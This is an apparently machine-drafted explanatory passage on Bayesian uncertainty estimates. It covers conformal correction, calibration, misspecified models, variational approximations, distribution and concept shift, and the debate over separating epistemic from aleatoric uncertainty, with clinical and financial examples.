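Conformal prediction can correct a Bayesian model's intervals even when the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Fong and Holmes use the model to judge how well each possible outcome for a new patient would fit in with past patients. To build an 80% region, their method works as follows:

1. Fit the Bayesian model to the n past patients and draw thousands of samples from the posterior.
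2. Choose a candidate outcome y for the new patient, and pretend that it is the real one.
3. Update the posterior for this extra case. Instead of refitting the model, give each sample a weight proportional to the probability density it assigns to y.
4. Use the weighted samples to compute the predictive density of every past patient's actual outcome and of the candidate. These densities are the scores, and a low score means a poor fit.
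5. Find the share of the n + 1 scores that are no higher than the candidate's. Keep y if this share is more than 20%.
6. Repeat for a grid of candidates, and report all those that remain.

The coverage guarantee comes from ranking the scores. Suppose a new patient is exchangeable with 99 past patients, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. The score of the new patient's real outcome is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The method rejects outcomes whose scores rank in the lowest 20, so it rejects the real outcome 20% of the time. A bad model makes the regions wider or oddly shaped, but their coverage stays at 80% or more, apart from small errors due to the grid and the sampling.

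Exchangeability is a strong assumption that fails if the new patient comes from a different kind of hospital, or if next month's stock returns behave differently from past ones. The 80% coverage is also guaranteed only on average over many datasets and patients, not for any particular patient.

Fong and Holmes tested the method on records of 442 people with diabetes, predicting how far the disease would progress. With a sensible prior, the Bayesian 80% intervals contained 80.6% of outcomes. With a prior wrongly concentrated on very low noise levels, they contained only 56.3%. The conformal intervals contained about 81% in both cases, and with the sensible prior they were less than 2% wider than the Bayesian ones. Drawing the posterior samples took more than 20 seconds, and the conformal step added less than one.

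For grouped data, the method can rank the new case only against others in its group, which guarantees the coverage in each group. Here are the results for the five simulated groups:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 52% | 3.6 | 81% | 7.3 |
| 1.24 | 83% | 3.7 | 79% | 4.0 |
| 1.11 | 83% | 3.6 | 80% | 3.5 |
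| 0.76 | 97% | 3.6 | 82% | 2.3 |
| 0.28 | 100% | 3.6 | 84% | 1.2 |

The conformal intervals are wider where the noise is larger, so their widths can now be used to flag noisy cases. When the noise was equal across cases, as the model assumes, the intervals were about 13% wider than necessary.

Conformal prediction is less attractive for yes-or-no outcomes. On breast tumours, the Bayesian 80% sets contained the right diagnosis 99% of the time, and the conformal sets 81%. But the conformal sets averaged only 0.81 diagnoses, so at least 19% of them were empty. The method reached its target by giving no answer for patients whom the Bayesian model would usually have diagnosed correctly. It also cannot repair an interval for a risk, like Sam's, because it guarantees coverage only for outcomes.

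A decision may also depend on a probability rather than an interval, such as the chance that a fund loses more than 20%. Cella and Martin (2022), in *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, argue that good coverage does not make all such probabilities reliable. Their standard requires that cases where an event happens after a forecast of 10% or less make up at most 10% of all cases, and likewise for every other level. In an example with five observations, two Bayesian models failed this standard. Cella and Martin instead use the shares from step 5 to give each event an upper probability, which is the largest share for any outcome that counts as the event. They concede that Bayesians may find the standard too strict. A fund can still follow the practical advice to test the particular probability it acts on.

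### Matching confidence and uncertainty in medical images

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* changes how a Bayesian network learns instead of correcting the finished model. It aims to give correct predictions high confidence and low entropy, and wrong ones low confidence and high entropy. During training, a penalty pushes confidence above 90% for correct predictions and below 90% for wrong ones. It also pushes the entropy towards the lowest or highest value possible at that confidence. For example, if a network gives one of three diagnoses a probability of 60%, the entropy is 0.67 when a single alternative has the other 40%, and 0.95 when two alternatives share it equally.

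After training, a second step rescales the predictions with two temperatures, one that sharpens the confident predictions and one that softens the doubtful ones.

The main test used 8,483 chest X-rays showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or no disease. The training penalty raised accuracy from 95% to 97%. The share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 43% to 90%, compared with 63% for Monte Carlo dropout. The original network must therefore have been uncertain about more than half of the images despite classifying them correctly, and the penalty cut this share to 10% or less. That would save doctors many needless reviews. But a network with 97% accuracy that was certain about every image would score 97% on this measure, so a high score does not show that the network is uncertain when it is wrong.

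The two temperatures reduced the paper's own measure of error, the distance from the ideal link between confidence and entropy, from 1.44% to 0.79%. But they raised the ordinary calibration error from 0.56% to 1.00%, while a single temperature lowered it to 0.39%. A hospital that compares the predicted probability with a treatment threshold should therefore prefer the single temperature.

On 8,500 X-rays showing other chest conditions, the network's uncertainty distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.745, up from 0.711 before the temperatures were applied. However, the images of each diagnosis came from different collections, and according to the paper, differences in equipment or processing may have affected the results. A network could score well partly by recognising where an image came from.

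The gains were smaller on two other tasks. The penalty raised accuracy from 80% to 81% on photographs of diabetic eye disease and from 81% to 85% on skin lesions. After both steps, the ordinary calibration error was still 8.6% for the eye images and 7.5% for the skin lesions. All the tests used existing images, and no doctor saw the resulting flags.

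## Why the intervals can be wrong without warning

All these tests use past cases, so an interval can pass them and still be wrong for the next patient or the next month. Some errors exist from the start because the model, the approximation or the prior is wrong. Others appear later, when new patients differ from the old ones or when the same kinds of patients start to have different outcomes.

### A wrong model

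Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the parameter values the analyst has allowed. If none of them is right, more data narrow the posterior around the least bad one.

Suppose a fund's daily returns average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, but extreme days are more common than a bell curve allows. (Specifically, the returns follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.) The fund fits a bell curve anyway. Its 95% credible interval for the volatility is about 0.18 percentage points wide after 250 days and 0.06 points wide after 2,500. With enough data the posterior settles on 1%, which is the right volatility for the wrong curve:

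| | Fitted bell curve | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days inside the 95% interval | 95% | 96% |
| 99% Value at Risk | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Loss of 5% or more in a day | Once in 14,000 years | Once in 2.5 years |

The 95% interval would pass a coverage test. The error is in the far tail, where the fund has few observations and could lose the most.

A more flexible model does not always solve the problem. Two Bayesian models failed Cella and Martin's standard in the example with five observations, which came from a flat distribution between −5 and 5. One model was a bell curve and the other was a flexible mixture of many bell curves, but both gave misleading probabilities that the next value would lie between 3 and 5.

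A wrong model can also make its own errors look like noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, consider networks that predict both an average and a noise variance. Such a network learns the noise from its own errors, so roughly

learned noise variance = true noise variance + (error in the average)²

If a glucose forecast is 4 mg/dl too low and the true noise has a standard deviation of 3, the network learns a noise standard deviation of 5. The 95% prediction interval still contains about 97% of outcomes. But the hospital would conclude that it needs a better glucose sensor, even though a better model would remove most of the error.

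Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with an ensemble of ten networks and an invented curve that was steep and almost free of noise on one side. The networks all smoothed over the steep part in the same way, so their predictions agreed. The ensemble therefore estimated low epistemic uncertainty and high noise there, when the epistemic uncertainty was actually high and the noise low.

The researchers also trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 new datasets, to see how much predictions vary when the data vary too. The ensemble's predictions varied much less than those of the 200 networks because all its members had learned from the same dataset. The other methods tested also underestimated this variation. The researchers recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking separately for bias.

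### A poor approximation to the posterior

Even with the right model, variational inference tends to give ranges that are too narrow, because its usual version (the mean-field approximation) ignores the links between parameters. Suppose the exact posterior for two regression coefficients is a two-dimensional bell curve in which each has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ = 0.9. The best mean-field approximation gives each coefficient the variance

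1 − ρ² = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

When two coefficients are strongly correlated in a Gaussian posterior, mean-field variational inference gives each one the variance it would have if the other were known exactly. This happens because the method minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalises putting probability where the exact posterior has almost none. The exact posterior is a long, thin diagonal ridge, and only a small, round approximation fits inside it.

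The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44, so a 95% interval for either coefficient holds only 61% of the exact posterior probability. Predictions combine the coefficients, and the size of the error depends on the patient. The table shows the uncertainty in the log-odds for a patient who is one unit above average on both inputs, and for another who is one unit above on the first and one unit below on the second:

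| | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation | Probability inside the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either coefficient | 1.00 | 0.44 | 61% |
| Patient high on both inputs | 1.95 | 0.62 | 46% |
| Patient high on one, low on the other | 0.45 | 0.62 | 99% |

Under the exact posterior, the uncertainty for the first patient is more than four times that for the second, but the approximation gives both patients the same interval. Widening every interval by the same factor would not restore the difference.

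The approximation is also worst for the patients whose predictions most need to be flagged as uncertain. When two inputs usually move in opposite directions in the training data, and the prior is weak, their coefficients have a strong positive correlation. A patient who is high on both inputs is unusual in such data, and the approximation shrinks that patient's interval the most.

### A default prior on network weights

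In the clinic's example, the prior described a familiar quantity, the share of patients with a side effect. A network's prior covers thousands of weights that have no medical meaning, and the usual choice is an independent bell curve for each. This choice affects the predictions, possibly in ways nobody intended.

Many networks use units whose output is zero on one side of a point and a straight line on the other. With one input x, a unit computes max(0, wx + b) and bends at x = −b/w. If w and b both have standard normal priors, 94% of the bends lie between −10 and 10. Bends further out are slight because they require a small w. The prior therefore builds in the assumption that the trend fitted at the edge of the data will continue in nearly a straight line.

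Suppose x is a standardised blood test, with most training patients between −2 and 2. The log-odds of illness equal a slope times x, and the posterior for the slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The predictions are:

| Test result | Average risk | 95% interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 55% to 86% |
| 5 | 97% | 75% to 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% to 100% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% to 100% |

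The interval shrinks from 31 points to about 1 as the patient becomes less like anyone in the training data. The average risk approaches 99.4%, the posterior probability that the slope is positive. A result of 20 might be a typing error, or the illness might behave differently at such levels, but the prior gives these possibilities almost no weight. This could explain why most of the models Ulmer and colleagues tested became more confident when a measurement was multiplied by up to 10,000.

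On the log-odds scale, the interval widens with distance, from 1.6 units at a result of 1 to 31 units at a result of 20. A hospital that wants to catch unusual patients could measure the spread on that scale, although the 2024 intensive-care study showed that this spread is a poor guide to errors among ordinary patients. A Gaussian process with a bell-shaped kernel avoids the problem because its prior lets the function change direction anywhere, so its uncertainty returns to the prior level far from the data.

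### New kinds of patient

Covariate shift is a change in the kinds of cases a model is used on, while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to receive older patients. Bayesian averaging ought to help here, because plausible models should give different predictions for unfamiliar cases.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian averaging can make a network less accurate when new data differ from the training data. They sampled the weights of image networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a crude approximation did not cause the result. On ordinary photographs, a Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network with the most probable weights. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the Bayesian network was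 right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

The intervals can be wrong because the training data do not constrain some of the network's weights. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the computer stores as zero. The weights attached to those pixels multiply zero, so they have no effect on the fit, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each network sampled from the posterior therefore has random values for these weights. When noise brightens the corners of a new image, the random weights affect the prediction. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so a single network trained that way ignores the corners.

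Hospital records can have the same structure. If no patient in the training data took a certain drug, its column contains only zeros, and predictions for the first patient who takes it depend partly on random weights. In principle, the sampled predictions should differ from one another, which would at least indicate a problem, but Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, not the coverage of intervals.

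One proposed prior keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary. The network then largely ignores a new drug, which makes predictions more stable but gives no warning. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead makes the prior depend on the new cases, so that uncertainty rises for those far from the training data. This is closer to what is needed to flag unfamiliar cases, and the paper reports much better uncertainty estimates under shift. However, the method is trained on shifts simulated by drawing small samples from the existing data, and these samples cannot contain a kind of patient that the data lack.

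The most direct recent test of coverage comes from an engineering paper, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026). It compared 12 methods, including Gaussian processes, a mean-field Bayesian network, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, on seven datasets. Each method was trained on one range of conditions and tested on another. For instance, the methods learned the strength of concrete up to 28 days old and then predicted the strength of older concrete. In five datasets the new cases lay outside the training range, and in the other two the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed.

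Under these severe shifts, the average coverage of 95% intervals ranged from 40% to 75% across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, and no method was reliably better than the others. Some Gaussian process intervals contained every outcome, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. The researchers chose the kernel using the training conditions, and this choice changed coverage by up to 47 percentage points in either direction.

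Improvements from tuning on familiar data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe shift. A hospital therefore can't find the method that will work best for new kinds of patients by testing only on its current ones. The ensembles' intervals were too narrow, but they still tended to be widest where the errors were largest, which is more encouraging for their use as flags.

Ensembles are also limited in how strongly they can flag an unusual case. *Position* (2026), which is not the paper by Jiménez and colleagues, points out that the extra entropy from disagreement among M networks cannot exceed log M, or about 1.6 for five networks. Once the networks reach that limit, an even stranger case gets the same score.

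### When the link to outcomes changes

Suppose a hospital changes its treatment protocol for heart attacks, and the new protocol is worse. Patients arrive with the same ages, blood pressures and test results as before, but 10% of those with a predicted risk of 5% now die. This is concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The model computes the same risk and the same interval from the same measurements, so the doctor sees no change in the model's output.

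*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proves that no better score could have helped. Imagine a detector that looks at the scores of a batch of patients and decides whether they came before or after the change. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates in the two situations. Let δ be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event that involves only the inputs. Then

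balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

The proof has two steps:

1. The best detector's accuracy depends only on how far apart the two distributions of scores are.
2. Calculating a score from the inputs cannot move the two distributions further apart than the inputs already were.

If δ is 0.2, no detector can exceed 60% accuracy. If the inputs look exactly the same, δ is 0 and no detector can do better than a coin toss, however many patients it examines. The inputs must match as a group, not only one by one, because a detector could also pick up a change in how patients' measurements vary together.

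The paper's score, Sanderink's learned error predictor, is not Bayesian, but the proof requires only that the score be a fixed function of the inputs. A Bayesian model's posterior is also fixed after training, so the width of a credible interval, the entropy and the disagreement between sampled models depend only on that posterior and the patient's inputs. Monte Carlo methods add random draws, but these are the same before and after the change, so they carry no information about it.

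The argument no longer applies if the model keeps learning from new outcomes, but an ordinary update may react very slowly. After 1,000 patients, the clinic's posterior has a mean of 30% and an interval from 27% to 33%. A new version of the drug then raises the true rate of side effects to 60%. After 100 more patients, 60 of whom have the side effect, the posterior mean is 33% and the interval runs from 30% to 35%. The interval is slightly narrower and still far below 60%, because the model assumes that the rate never changes. Comparing the 60 observed side effects with the predicted 30 would have revealed the problem at once.

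The paper illustrates the theorem with 10,000 photographs. The researcher left the images unchanged and shuffled their correct labels in 95 different ways. The network's average loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.3, but the uncertainty scores did not change, and their AUROC for detecting the bad cases was exactly 0.5. Seven other methods that use only inputs, including disagreement between two networks, also scored 0.5. None of these methods uses the labels, so this result was inevitable and the test only confirms the logic. When the images were blurred or otherwise damaged, the same uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting batches on which the network did badly.

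In practice, when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, the inputs usually change too. On the AI-related stocks from Sanderink's backtest, the average uncertainty score had an AUROC of about 0.55 for detecting days when the model's ranking failed, measured over 1,865 trading days. In the first months of 2024 the AUROC was 0.75, which the paper attributes to inputs that changed at the same time. Those 84 days contain only about four separate 20-day return periods, so the higher result could also be luck. A hospital or fund should still watch for unusual inputs, but their absence doesn't show that the model still works.

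The paper's remedy is to monitor outcomes, as the gate described earlier does. The gate's AUROC of 0.72 is not directly comparable with the uncertainty score's 0.55, because the gate's target was the ranking's success over a period that had already ended, and success tends to persist. On the same-day target used for the uncertainty score, the gate's AUROC was 0.52.

A faster monitor checks the rankings against the first five trading days of returns instead of waiting 20 days for the full return. It adds up the shortfalls and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It detected periods when the rankings had broken down with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the slower monitor. Among 21 breakdowns without an earlier change in the inputs, the faster monitor caught 10 and the slower one caught 5. When both caught a breakdown, the faster one was typically 25 trading days earlier.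 But it still missed the other 11, and the theorem shows only that detecting such a breakdown requires outcomes, not that outcomes are enough.

In the heart-attack example, suppose 50 patients a month have a predicted risk of 5%. After four months the hospital would expect 10 deaths but see about 20, a gap of more than three standard errors. Checking deaths within seven days as well as 30 would shorten the wait for each outcome, but the hospital would still need enough patients to detect a gap.

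### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

To know whether a wide interval calls for more data or a better test, a hospital has to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether current methods can do this.

The critics' main evidence is that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, describes experiments in which the two were almost perfectly correlated. They were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and about equally good at predicting disagreement between human labellers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), their rank correlation reached 91% for a network trained with Bayes by Backprop. *Position* (2026) even found that average epistemic uncertainty was lower when a larger share of the test images was unfamiliar.

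Correlation alone does not prove that the split has failed. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals from light sensors, notes that some correlation is inevitable because training data contain fewer examples of the noisiest cases. It says the correlation should still be low, and advises caution in using the split for diagnosis.

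More fundamentally, ordinary data cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model needs either two independent outcomes for the same input or assumptions about how the data arise. Pairs help because the more one outcome would change the prediction for the next, the greater the epistemic uncertainty. In the clinic's example, after 10 patients, learning that the next patient had the side effect would raise the prediction for the one after from 30% to 33%. After 1,000 patients, it would raise the prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points. The clinic can calculate this only because it assumes that all its patients share the same side-effect rate.

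A single posterior like the clinic's measures the uncertainty from a limited sample but leaves out doubt about the prior and the likelihood. Caprio and colleagues go further and argue that a single Bayesian network cannot capture epistemic uncertainty at all, since choosing one prior and one likelihood amounts to claiming perfect knowledge of both. This is too strong, because uncertainty from a limited sample is also epistemic.

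Defenders of the split have built models that estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between the two estimates in its comparisons. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, and the aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity in the inputs. This is stronger evidence than a low correlation, because two meaningless scores could also be uncorrelated.

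*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) responds to a proof that no calculation from the predictive distribution alone can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It trains a separate set of parameters for each, using an outside measure of ambiguity to train the aleatoric set. Its proof that the two estimates become uncorrelated assumes that the model's limitations are unrelated to the ambiguity of the data. The pulse-signal study gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since noisy cases are often also rare.

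Both sides can be right, because the successful methods use repeated outcomes for the same case, which ordinary training data lack. A hospital can sometimes collect these by asking several radiologists to read the same scans or by repeating a blood test, but a fund cannot, because each stock has only one return for each month. Without repeated outcomes, a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty is weak evidence that more data would not help.
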